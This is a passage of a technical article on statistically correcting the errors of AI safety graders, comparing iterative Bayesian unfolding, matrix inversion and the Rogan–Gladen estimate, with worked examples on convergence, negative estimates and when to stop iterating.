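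Three iterations from a uniform start do not improve the estimate here, although D'Agostini reported in 2010 that two or three usually recover the true distribution quite accurately. The third estimate of the rate of at least partly harmful output is 17.3%, no better than the uncorrected 17.2%, and the first two are worse than no correction. Most outputs from a well-behaved model are harmless, so a uniform start is far from the true distribution.

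A better starting guess greatly improves the early estimates. Starting from the observed verdict shares (82.8%, 11.6% and 5.6%), three iterations give 88.5%, 8.5% and 3.0%. Physicists usually start from a simulation's prediction, and an evaluator could similarly start from the results for an earlier model. The iterations converge to the same limit from each of these starting guesses, but early estimates still depend on the guess.

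The limit matches the true distribution exactly only because the example uses expected verdicts. D'Agostini ran the same kind of test in 1995, with four distributions and two severe response matrices, and recovered the true distribution every time. With real counts, which vary by chance, the procedure converges to a different distribution.

### Why the iteration works

It converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate, the distribution under which the observed verdicts would have been most probable. If every output gets a verdict, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

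ℓ(P) = Σ_j n_j log(Σ_i R_ji P_i)

This is the multinomial form, which assumes a fixed number of outputs. Physicists usually treat each count as an independent Poisson variable, because the total number of particle collisions is random, but the iteration is the same.

The steps are an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for problems with missing data. Here, the missing data are the true categories of the outputs. If evaluators knew them, they could estimate the shares by counting. The expectation step (steps 2 and 3 above) fills in the missing counts with their expected values under the current guess. The maximisation step then estimates the shares as if these counts had been observed.

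A short proof shows that an iteration never lowers the likelihood. Let P be the current guess, with q_ij calculated from it, and let P′ be any other distribution. Since the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms,

log Σ_i R_ji P′_i ≥ Σ_i q_ij log(R_ji P′_i / q_ij)

The two sides are equal when P′ = P. Multiplying by n_j and adding up over the verdicts gives a lower bound on ℓ(P′):

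B(P′) = Σ_i x_i log P′_i + constant

Among all distributions, the one that maximises B has shares proportional to x_i, and that is exactly the distribution the procedure chooses next. Therefore

ℓ(new P) ≥ B(new P) ≥ B(P) = ℓ(P)

In the example with 10,000 outputs, the log-likelihood starts 4,194 below its maximum. It is 808 below after one iteration, 205 after two, 69 after three and 3.5 after ten. With 1,000 outputs in the same proportions, the gap after ten iterations would be 0.35, so the tenth estimate of harmful output, 11.1%, would fit the data almost as well as the final estimate of 10%.

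Zech (2012), in *Iterative unfolding with the Richardson-Lucy algorithm*, credits Vardi and colleagues and Mülthei and Schorr with proving that the iteration converges to the maximum of ℓ for Poisson counts. The proof is needed because steps that never lower ℓ could still stall before reaching the maximum. Because ℓ is concave, it has no lower local maxima where the iteration could get stuck. According to Licciardi and Quilain (2021), in *A data-driven convergence criterion for iterative unfolding of smeared spectra*, the limit does not depend on the starting distribution if the response matrix has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted combination of the others.

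The multiplication also keeps later estimates from being negative if the starting shares are positive, because each estimate is a product and sum of non-negative numbers. A category that starts at zero stays at zero (in D'Agostini's words, "if a cause does not exist it cannot be invented"), because each update multiplies the category's previous share.

An evaluator who assumed that the model never produced fully harmful output, and started that category at zero, would end up with 88.5% harmless and 11.5% partly harmful. Refolding this estimate, by multiplying it by the response matrix, would reveal the problem, because it predicts 407 fully harmful verdicts and the grader gave 560. Evaluators should therefore give every possible category a positive starting share, even a small one.

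Researchers in several fields have discovered this iteration. Richardson published it in 1972 for restoring blurred images, Lucy in 1974 for astronomical data, and Shepp and Vardi in 1982 for reconstructing medical scans. Zhu, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Unfolding for Cross Section Measurements*, also cite Kondor, who described a version for continuous variables in 1983 as the "method of convergent weights". D'Agostini added a note to his 1995 paper saying that, after the preprint appeared, two colleagues had told him of similar methods in analyses from the OPAL and ALEPH experiments. Evaluators can apply proofs and software from all of these fields to graders.

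### Is it Bayesian?

Step 2 uses Bayes' theorem, but a Bayesian analysis involves more. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and uses the data once to turn the prior into a posterior. Here the unknown is the whole distribution of true categories, which physicists call a spectrum, so the prior should assign a probability to every possible spectrum.

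D'Agostini explained in 2010 that the flat starting spectrum in his method is different from a flat prior over spectra. A flat prior over spectra means that every mixture of harmless, partly harmful and fully harmful outputs is equally plausible, whereas starting from a flat spectrum means believing that the mixture is one third of each. D'Agostini calls this a strong assumption that usually doesn't match what physicists believe, and it would be absurd for most language models.

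He applied Bayes' theorem to individual causes and effects because applying it to whole spectra led to a calculation he could not do directly. For given true counts, the number of outputs with each verdict is a sum of contributions from categories with different probabilities, and the distribution of that sum has no simple formula. The result of the first iteration still reflects the flat guess, so he used that result as the starting point for the next iteration.

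Iterating uses the same data repeatedly, and D'Agostini concedes that "we cannot squeeze the same data twice!" In a talk in Hamburg in May 2010, he called the iteration a "dirty trick". He argues that keeping the first result would be even less Bayesian, since nobody believes the prior behind it, and that iterating is a pragmatic way to approach the answer that a flat prior over spectra would have given. His 2010 program lets users supply a probability distribution over starting spectra, but he warns that this distribution may be hard to write down.

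The defence is sound for the estimate the iteration converges to. That estimate has the highest likelihood, so it is the most probable spectrum under a flat prior over spectra. The defence is weaker for an estimate from an early iteration, which depends on the flat starting guess and the number of iterations. *Statistical unfolding of elementary particle spectra* (2015) objects that the effect of stopping early is hard to interpret physically. Reusing the data also causes an error in the uncertainties. Bourbeau and Hampel-Arias, citing work by Adye, explain that D'Agostini's 1995 error formula is valid only for the first iteration, because every later starting point already depends on the observed counts.

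Schmitt (2016), in *Data Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics*, goes further and calls the resemblance to Bayes' theorem accidental. That seems too strong, because the expectation step needs the probability of each category given a verdict, and Bayes' theorem is the correct way to calculate it. Zech also notes that the algorithm was originally derived with Bayesian arguments. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* gives a fairer account, in which physicists call the method Bayesian because it updates a prior, although it fundamentally maximises a likelihood.

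*Fully Bayesian Unfolding* (Choudalakis, 2012) presents a fully Bayesian version, which treats the expected number of events in each true category as unknown. The observed counts then follow Poisson distributions, and the likelihood is their product. The result is a posterior probability for every possible spectrum, with no iterations and no starting point. The main difficulty is computation when there are many categories. Choudalakis considers evaluating the posterior on a regular grid practical only up to about four categories.

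Graders often have no more than four categories. With three categories and shares in steps of one percentage point, a computer can check all 5,151 possible distributions almost instantly. D'Agostini's practical reason for avoiding a prior over spectra therefore does not apply to most graders. The iteration can also support a Bayesian analysis. *Empirical-Bayes Unfolding of γ-ray Spectra* (2026) uses it to set the centre and width of a prior quickly, then makes the final estimate by other means.

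### The case for and against inverting the matrix

If the maximum-likelihood estimate is the goal, there may be a quicker way to get it. The expected verdict counts are the response matrix times the true counts. When there are as many verdicts as categories and the matrix has an inverse, multiplying the observed counts by that inverse gives an estimate immediately:

x = R⁻¹ n

In the example, this recovers 90%, 7% and 3% in a single step.

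D'Agostini rejects inversion as wrong in principle, whatever results it gives. He argues that the equation holds for expected counts, but observed counts fluctuate around them, so applying the inverse to observed counts treats a probabilistic problem as deterministic linear algebra. As a result, inversion can produce negative numbers of events.

Suppose the grader in the example judges only 100 outputs and labels 83 harmless, 14 partly harmful and 3 fully harmful. Chance variation could easily produce these counts. Inversion gives 88.6% harmless, 13.1% partly harmful and −1.7% fully harmful, but a share can't be negative. The iteration converges to 89.5% harmless, 10.5% partly harmful and 0% fully harmful.

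The reply is that inversion doesn't need the observed counts to equal their expected values. If the response matrix is known, the average result over many repetitions is

E[R⁻¹ n] = R⁻¹ E[n] = R⁻¹ R x = x

The estimate is therefore unbiased, so errors in different batches cancel out on average. *Comparison of unfolding methods using RooFitUnfold* (2019) adds that, for Poisson counts and an invertible matrix, the maximum-likelihood estimates have the smallest variance possible for an unbiased method. Reygers (2020), in *Statistical Methods in Particle Physics*, tells students that the result of inversion "is not wrong, it is just not desirable". This answers D'Agostini's objection of principle, and a negative estimate can be read as a noisy measurement of a share close to zero.

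The practical objection to inversion is that when it sharpens the features of the true distribution that a detector has blurred, it also amplifies random fluctuations. With dozens of narrow energy ranges, the result can swing up and down from one range to the next. The problem is much milder for the three-category grader. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, the standard error of the fully harmful share is 1.1 percentage points after inversion, compared with 0.5 for a perfect grader. For the partly harmful share, the figures are 2.3 and 0.8 points.

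A jagged result can still contain accurate information. Schmitt simulated a momentum distribution with a width of 1.80 and unfolded it with several methods. Inversion gave a jagged histogram, but a curve fitted to it had a width of 1.80 ± 0.06. D'Agostini's procedure gave 2.24 ± 0.02 after a single step, which was far too wide despite its small uncertainty. It gave 1.91 ± 0.07 after 20 further iterations and 1.75 ± 0.06 after 1,000. This was one simulated dataset, so the small differences between the better results mean little.

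Iterating for long enough does not avoid the noise either. D'Agostini acknowledged in 1995 that endless iteration produces, in some sense, the inverse of the response matrix, with the same strong fluctuations. Betancourt concludes that the method is basically iterative matrix inversion and is vulnerable to the problems it was meant to solve. According to Schmitt, when there are as many verdicts as categories, the iterations should converge to the same result as inversion if all the inverted values are positive. Any reduction in noise must then come from stopping early or smoothing between iterations, both of which add some bias.

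The iteration cannot return negative shares, so its limit differs from the inversion result when inversion gives a negative value. This biases the limit upward when a true share is close to zero. For example, if a model never produces fully harmful output, inversion gives some estimates above zero and some below, and they average to zero. The iteration replaces the negative estimates with zeros and keeps the positive ones, so its average is too high. Licciardi and Quilain describe the limit as unbiased when the response matrix is known exactly, but this bias remains even then. In a single report, a zero is easier to explain than a negative rate. An evaluator who plans to average results over many small batches should keep the negative values, or combine the counts before correcting them.

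D'Agostini's other objection is that an inverse may not exist. If a grader responded in the same way to partly and fully harmful outputs, the columns for those two categories would be identical and inversion would fail. The iteration would still return an answer, but each step would multiply both categories by the same factor, so their ratio would never change from the starting guess. D'Agostini recognised this in 1995 and called it the best result that the assumptions allow. The result can still mislead, because a uniform starting guess would give equal shares of partly and fully harmful output whatever the true shares were. Nothing in the result would show that the data had not informed the split, whereas a failed inversion would reveal the problem.

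The iteration has a clearer advantage when there are more possible verdicts than categories, as with a ten-point score and three levels of harm. The response matrix then has no ordinary inverse. Gardiner (2024), in *Mathematical methods for neutrino cross-section extraction*, gives a least-squares formula to replace it, but the plain form of that formula weights every verdict count equally, even though rare and common verdicts are measured with different precision. The iteration needs no change and accounts for these differences through the likelihood.

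Neither method corrects for a wrong response matrix. If the evaluator uses R but the grader's true matrix is R*, inversion gives R⁻¹R*x on average instead of x. Licciardi and Quilain show that the limit of the iteration has the same error, so further iterations only bring the estimate closer to the wrong answer.

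## Unfolding a two-category grader

Many safety evaluations use two categories, harmful and harmless, and a grader with two verdicts. The unfolded distribution is then a single number, the harmful-output rate θ. Simple algebra shows that the iterations converge to the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

As before, the expected flagged rate is p = f + Jθ, with J = s − f. Solving for θ gives

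θ̂ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the HarmBench classifier, with s = 0.974 and f = 0.16, flags 200 of 1,000 outputs. If every output were harmless, it would flag about 160. Each harmful output that replaces a harmless one raises the expected number of flags by J = 0.814. The 40 extra flags therefore correspond to 40/0.814 ≈ 49 harmful outputs, a rate of 4.9%.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Machine-learning researchers call the formula "adjusted classify and count" (Bunse, *On Multi-Class Extensions of Adjusted Classify and Count*). Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders.

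The estimate can be very sensitive to f when the condition is rare. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the rate from 5.3% to 2.4%. With no false positives in the validation study, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1.0%. An evaluator who measures f on a few dozen harmless outputs could get similarly unstable estimates.

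### Where the iterations settle

Let θ be the current estimate and m = f + Jθ the flagged rate that it predicts. The iterative Bayesian update for the harmful category is

new θ = θ [ s p/m + (1 − s)(1 − p)/(1 − m) ]

The first term in the brackets comes from flagged outputs and the second from unflagged ones. Subtracting θ and putting everything over a common denominator gives

new θ − θ = θ (s − m)(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

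Since s − m = J(1 − θ) and p − m = J(θ̂ − θ), this becomes

new θ − θ = ρ² (θ̂ − θ), where ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ) / (m(1 − m))

Each iteration therefore moves the estimate a fraction ρ² of the way to the Rogan–Gladen value. The fraction is the squared correlation between the true category and the verdict, calculated as if the current estimate were the true rate. It is less than 1 for any imperfect grader, because

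m(1 − m) − J²θ(1 − θ) = θ s(1 − s) + (1 − θ) f(1 − f)

and the right-hand side is positive.

The update leaves θ unchanged only at 0, 1 and θ̂. If p lies strictly between f and s, θ̂ lies strictly between 0 and 1. From any start other than 0 or 1, the estimate then moves towards θ̂ without overshooting. It therefore converges to a fixed point, and θ̂ is the only one it can reach.

*Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* (Tasche, 2014) proves a version of this result for forecasting loan losses. In an invented mortgage portfolio, last year's loss rate is about 2.5%, and the mix of loans has since become riskier. The information about each loan is only weakly related to losses (squared correlation of 7.7%). One Bayesian update raises the forecast to 2.8%, while the full correction raises it to 7.3%.

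### Four iterations on an example

Take the same classifier and a flagged rate of 20%, and start from θ = 0.5. The starting guess predicts a flagged rate of 0.567, so the first update is

0.5 × (0.974 × 0.20/0.567 + 0.026 × 0.80/0.433) = 0.196

Further iterations give:

| Iteration | Estimated harmful-output rate | Share of remaining error that the next step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 67% |
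| 1 | 19.6% | 48% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 38% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 32% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 28% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 21% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 20% |
| Limit | 4.9% | 19% |

The fourth estimate is much better than the uncorrected 20%, but it is still two-thirds higher than the limit. *Unfolding algorithms and tests using RooUnfold* (Adye, 2011) reports that four iterations are usually enough with RooUnfold, a software package for physicists. Four are too few in this example, partly because it starts from a uniform guess, while RooUnfold starts from a simulation's prediction.

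Starting from the flagged rate instead of 50% saves only about one iteration. The fourth estimate is then 7.3%.

### Why rare harm slows the iterations

Near the limit, m is close to p, so each step multiplies the remaining error by

1 − J²θ̂(1 − θ̂) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, this factor is 0.81. When harm is rare, θ̂(1 − θ̂) is close to zero while p(1 − p) stays near f(1 − f), so the factor approaches 1 and the iterations converge more slowly. The table shows this for the HarmBench classifier, using expected flagged rates and iterations that start at 50%.

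| True rate | Flagged rate | Error factor near the limit | Steps to halve the error near the limit | Estimate after four iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.3% | 0.52 | 1 | 21.0% |
| 5% | 20.1% | 0.80 | 3 | 8.2% |
| 1% | 16.8% | 0.95 | 14 | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 16.1% | 0.995 | 141 | 4.9% |

In the last two rows, one model produces harmful output ten times as often as the other, but after four iterations their estimates are 5.5% and 4.9%, which would be a problem in practice.

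Convergence is slow because each verdict gives little information about the true category. *The Dynamic ECME Algorithm* (2010), reviewing earlier proofs, explains that the expectation-maximisation algorithm converges at a rate set by the fraction of information that is missing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the two quantities needed to calculate that fraction. If s and f are known, the statistical information about θ is J²/(p(1 − p)) per verdict and 1/(θ(1 − θ)) per human label. The ratio of the first to the second is ρ². At a true rate of 5%, 1,000 verdicts from this classifier provide as much information as about 200 human labels, and at 1% only as much as 47.

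When harm is rare, a low false-positive rate helps more than high sensitivity, because ρ² is then roughly J²θ/(f(1 − f)). Timm and colleagues' grader misses nearly a quarter of harmful responses, but its false-positive rate is only 2.3%. At a true rate of 1%, its error factor is 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the HarmBench classifier.

Slow convergence also makes it risky to stop when successive estimates barely differ. Near the limit, the error left after a step is about (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the size of that step, which is about four times in the worked example and about twenty times when the true rate is 1%. At that rate, an evaluator who started from 50% and stopped once the estimate changed by less than 0.1 percentage points would end up with an estimate of about 2%, roughly twice the true rate.

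### Flagged rates below the false-positive rate

Suppose the same classifier flags only 12% of a model's outputs. That is less than the 16% it should flag if every output were harmless, and the closed form gives

(0.12 − 0.16) / 0.814 = −4.9%

The iterations cannot reach a negative value. The slope of the log-likelihood has the same sign as p − m. Here p is below f and m is at least f, so the slope is negative for every possible θ. The likelihood therefore peaks at θ = 0, and the iterations converge to that value. Starting from 50%, the first four estimates are 12.9%, 6.1%, 3.6% and 2.3%, and the tenth is 0.3%.

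The fourth estimate, 2.3%, looks like an ordinary low rate, so an evaluator can't tell from it that the observed verdicts don't fit the response matrix. Evaluators should therefore calculate the closed form even when they plan to report an unfolded estimate.

Convergence is slowest when p equals f exactly. The remaining error then shrinks in proportion to one over the number of iterations, and after 100 of them this classifier would still give about 0.2%. Tasche warns that an evaluator watching such a sequence may be unable to tell whether the limit is zero or a small positive number. The article gives a test that avoids the wait. For each verdict, divide its probability for a harmful output by its probability for a harmless one, and average these ratios over the observed verdicts. If the average is 1 or less, the limit is zero. Here it is

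0.12 × 0.974/0.16 + 0.88 × 0.026/0.84 = 0.76

The test also works for two categories and more than two verdicts, where the simple closed form is no longer available.

There are three possible reasons for a flagged rate below f:

- By chance, the grader flagged unusually few of the outputs in this batch.
- The labelled sample gave too high an estimate of f.
- The grader really does have a lower false-positive rate on this model than on the ones in the labelled sample.

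The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points for the flagged rate, based on 1,000 outputs, and about 2.0 points for the estimate of f, based on 326 harmless outputs. A gap of four points is 1.7 times the combined standard error. If the model were completely harmless, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, so the gap is suspicious but not conclusive. If f had been estimated from several thousand labels, the same gap would make the third explanation much more likely.

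That explanation is plausible for graders. Lin and colleagues found that their grader's false positives were all refusals followed by harmless discussion, so a model that refuses in one sentence could easily have a lower f.

A negative estimate does not show that a model is harmless. For any grader better than chance, p cannot be less than f in expectation, so a flagged rate of 12% means that f is at most about 12% on this model and could be much lower. The true rate would be zero if f were 12%, 4.5% if f were 8%, and 12.3% if f were zero. Edwards and colleagues advise analysts to rule out combinations of sensitivity and specificity that are inconsistent with the observed rate. An evaluator who gets a clearly negative estimate should label some harmless outputs from the new model and measure f again.

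A non-negative estimate is only weak evidence that the matrix is right. Whenever p lies between f and s, some value of θ reproduces the flagged rate exactly, even if s and f are badly wrong. Refolding the estimate would then match the flagged rate perfectly, so this check can't detect errors in the matrix.

*Catching One in Five* reports a test in which the grader flagged nothing, and concludes that such a result cannot put any limit on the true rate without human labels. This is too strong if the grader's sensitivity is known. With a sensitivity of 20% and no flags among 1,000 independent outputs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about 1.5%. But the sensitivity in the paper is the share of failure patterns that the grader caught, which may differ from the share of individual failures it caught. If the share of individual failures is unknown, the conclusion is right.

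### Setting negative estimates to zero

Analysts usually replace a negative Rogan–Gladen estimate with zero and an estimate above 1 with 1. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, for example, sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate is below the grader's false-positive rate of 3.2%. Iterative unfolding converges to the same clipped estimate.

Clipped estimates are therefore also too high on average when the true rate is close to zero. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the clipped estimate was too high when the true rate was 5% or less and the specificity 95% or less. Without clipping, the average error was below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario. The HarmBench classifier has a specificity of 84%, which is in the range where clipping made the estimates too high. For a model with no harmful outputs,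 clipped estimates from batches of 1,000 outputs would average about 0.6%, even if s and f were known exactly.

A Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior on θ avoids both negative values and an exact zero. If the classifier flags 120 of 1,000 outputs, and s and f are treated as known, the posterior mean is about 0.4%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) compared this kind of estimate with the Rogan–Gladen estimate on about a million simulated datasets and found the Bayesian one slightly more accurate. However, the true rates in the simulations were drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%, as the prior assumes, so the result is weak evidence about models whose harmful-output rate is almost always below 5%. For these models, a uniform prior would tend to pull estimates upward.

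### What the iterations add

With two categories and two verdicts, converged iterations add to the closed form only by keeping the estimate between 0 and 1, which clipping does in one step. *Improved EM for Mixture Proportions with Applications to Nonparametric ML Estimation* (Yu, 2010) speeds up the iterations by removing the part of the response probabilities that the categories have in common. For a two-verdict grader, Yu's formula simplifies to the closed form, (p − f)/(s − f), clipped to between 0 and 1, so it reaches the answer in a single iteration from any start.

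Stopping early biases the estimate towards the starting guess. This can be dangerous when the guess comes from an earlier model. If the earlier model had a harmful-output rate of 1% and the classifier flags 20% of the new model's outputs, four iterations starting from 1% give an estimate of 1.9%. The closed form gives 4.9%, so stopping early would hide most of the increase.

Physicists accept some bias of this kind because the fully converged result is too noisy to be useful, according to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*. With a good two-category grader, the converged result is not that noisy. If s and f are known, the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 1/J times that of the flagged rate, or 1.23 times for this classifier.

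With 1,000 outputs and a flagged rate of 20%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the closed-form estimate and about 1.1 points for the estimate after four iterations starting from 50%. But the iterated estimate is also 3.2 points too high on average, which far outweighs the reduction in noise. It would be more accurate than the closed-form estimate only in batches of about 100 outputs or fewer.

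## Severity scales, harm categories and the stopping point

The converged estimate is usually precise enough to report when there are two categories, but it can become very noisy when a grader sorts outputs into several levels of severity or types of harm. Correcting for the grader's confusion between categories magnifies the chance variation in the verdict counts, and more so when the grader confuses more categories. Physicists limit this noise by stopping the iterations early, smoothing the estimates or using fewer categories.

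### How similar columns magnify noise

If a two-level grader picks the wrong level with probability ε, whichever level is correct, its Youden's J is 1 − 2ε. Inverting its 2 × 2 response matrix multiplies the noise by 1/J, which is 1.25 when ε is 0.1 and 10 when ε is 0.45. Richter (2017), in *Measurements of ZZ production with the ATLAS detector*, uses this matrix to show how inversion becomes unstable as ε approaches 0.5, where the two columns are identical.

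A longer scale has the same problem even if no two columns look alike. Take a severity scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and a grader that is never wrong by more than one level:

| Verdict | True level 1 | True level 2 | True level 3 | True level 4 | True level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
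| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

One model might have 200 outputs at each of five severity levels and another 220, 150, 260, 150 and 220. For the two models to match, 100 outputs would have to change level, but no expected verdict count differs by more than 5, because each verdict count includes outputs from neighbouring levels and the differences nearly cancel. By chance, a count of 200 in 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 13. Inversion amplifies chance differences as well as real ones, so a small fluctuation can change the estimated counts by dozens of outputs.

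The singular values of a matrix measure this shrinkage. Any change in the true distribution is a combination of a few basic patterns, and the matrix multiplies the size of each pattern by its singular value. For this grader, a broad shift from low to high severity has a singular value of 0.90, so it shrinks by only 10%. The alternating pattern in the example has a singular value of 0.096, and inversion multiplies its noise by 10.5. If the grader were right 60% of the time at the middle levels and 80% at the ends, inversion would multiply the noise in any pattern by at most 3.6.

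The next table applies this to a fairly safe model with 1,000 outputs, assuming the evaluator knows the response matrix exactly. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Level | True share | Expected verdicts | Standard error after inversion | Standard error with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62.0% | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8% | 25.5% | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6% | 6.0% | 6.9 | 0.8 |
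| 4 | 4% | 4.0% | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The standard errors at levels 2 to 4 are as large as the shares. Estimates from the converged iteration would vary somewhat less than those from inversion because they can't go below zero, but they would often be zero for one of these levels.

### What stopping early does

Early stopping reduces noise because the iterations recover different patterns at different speeds. If the true distribution is close to uniform and the starting shares are uniform, each iteration removes a fraction λ² of the remaining error in a pattern with singular value λ. This matches the two-category result, where λ equals Youden's J when the true rate is 50% and both error rates are equal. After k iterations, the estimate contains a share 1 − (1 − λ²)^k of the pattern, and the noise multiplier is that share divided by λ.

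| Pattern of change | Singular value | Noise multiplier, inversion | Share recovered after 4 iterations | Noise multiplier after 4 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From low levels to high | 0.90 | 1.1 | 99.9% | 1.1 |
| From the middle to both ends | 0.65 | 1.5 | 89% | 1.4 |
| From levels 2 and 5 to levels 1 and 4 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 40% | 1.2 |
| From levels 2 and 4 to levels 1, 3 and 5 | 0.10 | 10.5 | 4% | 0.4 |

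Four iterations therefore suppress nearly all the noise in the last pattern, but also 96% of any real change of that kind, so that part of the estimate stays close to the starting distribution.

This bias is large for the fairly safe model, whose distribution is far from uniform. With a starting estimate of 20% at each level and expected verdicts as the data, four iterations give 70.9%, 19.3%, 4.4%, 2.9% and 2.6% for levels 1 to 5. The estimate for level 2 is more than twice the true 8%. If levels 3 to 5 count as harmful, the estimated harmful-output rate is 9.8%, compared with a true rate of 12% and a flagged rate of 12.5%. Stopping after four iterations would therefore give a less accurate rate than making no correction.

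Physicists study this trade-off with the mean squared error, which adds the variance to the square of the bias and averages over the categories. This error usually falls at first as the bias shrinks, then rises as noise builds up. According to Zech's *Analysis of distorted measurements* (2016), the best number of iterations depends mainly on how strongly the detector blurs the data, and less on the shape of the true distribution. More blurring makes the singular values smaller and recovery slower, so no fixed number of iterations suits every response matrix.

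The lowest mean squared error also doesn't guarantee honest error bars. For *Comparison of unfolding methods using RooFitUnfold*, Brenner, Verschuuren and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with 20 energy ranges and unfolded each one. They measured coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which the error bar contains the true value, which should be 68.3% for one standard error. The number of iterations that minimised the mean squared error gave substantially lower coverage. Their formula for coverage, with bias b and standard error σ, shows why:

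coverage = Φ(b/σ + 1) − Φ(b/σ − 1)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bias equal to the standard error reduces coverage to 48%, and a bias twice as large reduces it to 16%. Also requiring average coverage to be within one percentage point of 68.3% largely fixed this loss of coverage in simulations.

### Rules for when to stop

Adye recommends about four iterations but notes that the number should in principle depend on the sample size and the choice of categories, although the results are usually not very sensitive to the number of iterations. Other physicists check whether the estimates have settled. In *An Unfolding Method for X-ray Spectro-Polarimetry* (2014), the unfolding stops once chi-squared changes by less than 5 between iterations. *Unfolding the True Atmospheric Neutrino Event Rate* (2019), an analysis for the IceCube neutrino detector, compares the change in a test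 statistic with its error bar. It used 25 iterations, with four as the fallback if the statistic diverged.

As with two categories, rules of this kind are risky because a small step can mean slow progress. In the five-level example, each iteration removes less than 1% of the remaining error in the slowest pattern, so the estimate appears to settle long before it has recovered that pattern.

Schmitt chose the number of iterations by minimising the average correlation between the errors in different categories. This gave 20 iterations for D'Agostini's procedure, and the result agreed well with the simulated truth. For a different iterative method, the same rule gave 3 iterations and the result was unsatisfactory.

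Zech's 2012 criterion stops the iterations when the estimate fits the observed data almost as well as the converged estimate does. In his tests, the resulting number of iterations was close to the best possible except for a narrow peak on a flat background with 5,000 events, where the flat region needed few iterations and the peak needed many. Severity scales may have a similar problem, since most outputs are at the harmless level and the rest form a thin tail.

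The criterion by Licciardi and Quilain compares the estimates directly. Let x_k be the estimate after k iterations, x_∞ the converged estimate, V_k the covariance matrix of x_k, and n the number of true categories. The evaluator stops at the first k for which

(x_k − x_∞)ᵀ V_k⁻¹ (x_k − x_∞) ≤ n η²

The analyst chooses the threshold η² by simulating several plausible true distributions. For each, the analyst finds the iteration at which the average bias becomes acceptably small and records how far the estimate at that iteration is from the converged one. The smallest of these distances sets the threshold. Licciardi and Quilain call the criterion data-driven because the converged estimate depends on the data and not on the starting distribution, though they acknowledge that choosing η² still requires simulations.

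They tested it on a distribution with two peaks, 12 true categories and 20 observed ones. Below about 10 iterations, the bias was large and coverage was poor. Between 10 and 20, coverage was above 60% for nominal 68% regions and above 80% for nominal 90% regions. Coverage reached the nominal values only from about 20 iterations. They note that tests based on simulation alone usually lead to fewer than five iterations, which is safe only if the real distribution is as close to the starting distribution as the simulated ones were. On one simulated dataset with random noise, their criterion gave 9, 11 or 13 iterations, depending on the starting distribution.

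These results are a good argument against stopping after four iterations by default. But the criterion requires the converged estimate, which for three or four categories will often be precise enough to report.

### Smoothing between iterations

D'Agostini's other remedy is to smooth each intermediate estimate before using it as the next starting guess. Bunse and colleagues do this by fitting a low-order polynomial to the estimated shares and mixing some of the fitted curve into the estimate. *Iterative-Bayesian unfolding of isotopic cosmic-ray fluxes measured by AMS-02* (2022) uses a flexible curve called a spline in the same way, and its estimates barely changed after the second iteration. This stability shows that the smoothing controlled the noise, but a smoothed sequence can still converge to a wrong answer. RooUnfold leaves smoothing off by default because Adye found it unnecessary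 and warns that it can bias the result.

Smoothing assumes that neighbouring categories have similar shares. Bunse and colleagues check this assumption with a measure of jaggedness:

ξ = (1 / min(6, n + 1)) Σ (−p_{i−1} + 2p_i − p_{i+1})²

where p_i is the share in category i and the sum runs over all categories except the first and last. The measure is 0 when the shares lie on a straight line and 1 for the most jagged distributions. For the star ratings in 28 categories of Amazon products, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.037.

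For the fairly safe model above, ξ is 0.082, more than twice the highest Amazon value and not far below 0.0995, the average for five-level distributions drawn at random. Almost all of the jaggedness comes from the drop between level 1 (80%) and level 2 (8%). A straight line fitted to these five shares passes through 36% at level 2 and −12% at level 5. Giving this line a weight of one-tenth when smoothing would raise the share at level 2 from 8% to 10.8% and cut the share at level 5 from 2% to 0.6%, though the next update would partly reverse these changes. Smoothing only the harmful levels would be more defensible, because shares often fall gradually as severity rises, but a grader with four harmful levels provides only four points for fitting a curve.

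Smoothing makes no sense for types of harm because they have no natural order, and listing weapons, fraud and harassment in a different order would change the answer. Early stopping does not depend on the order, but it still pulls the shares towards the starting guess. If two types have identical columns, the split between them never moves from that guess. *Neural Posterior Unfolding* (2025) points out that the procedure then also reports zero uncertainty about the split, when it should be as large as possible.

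### Evidence from ordinal quantification

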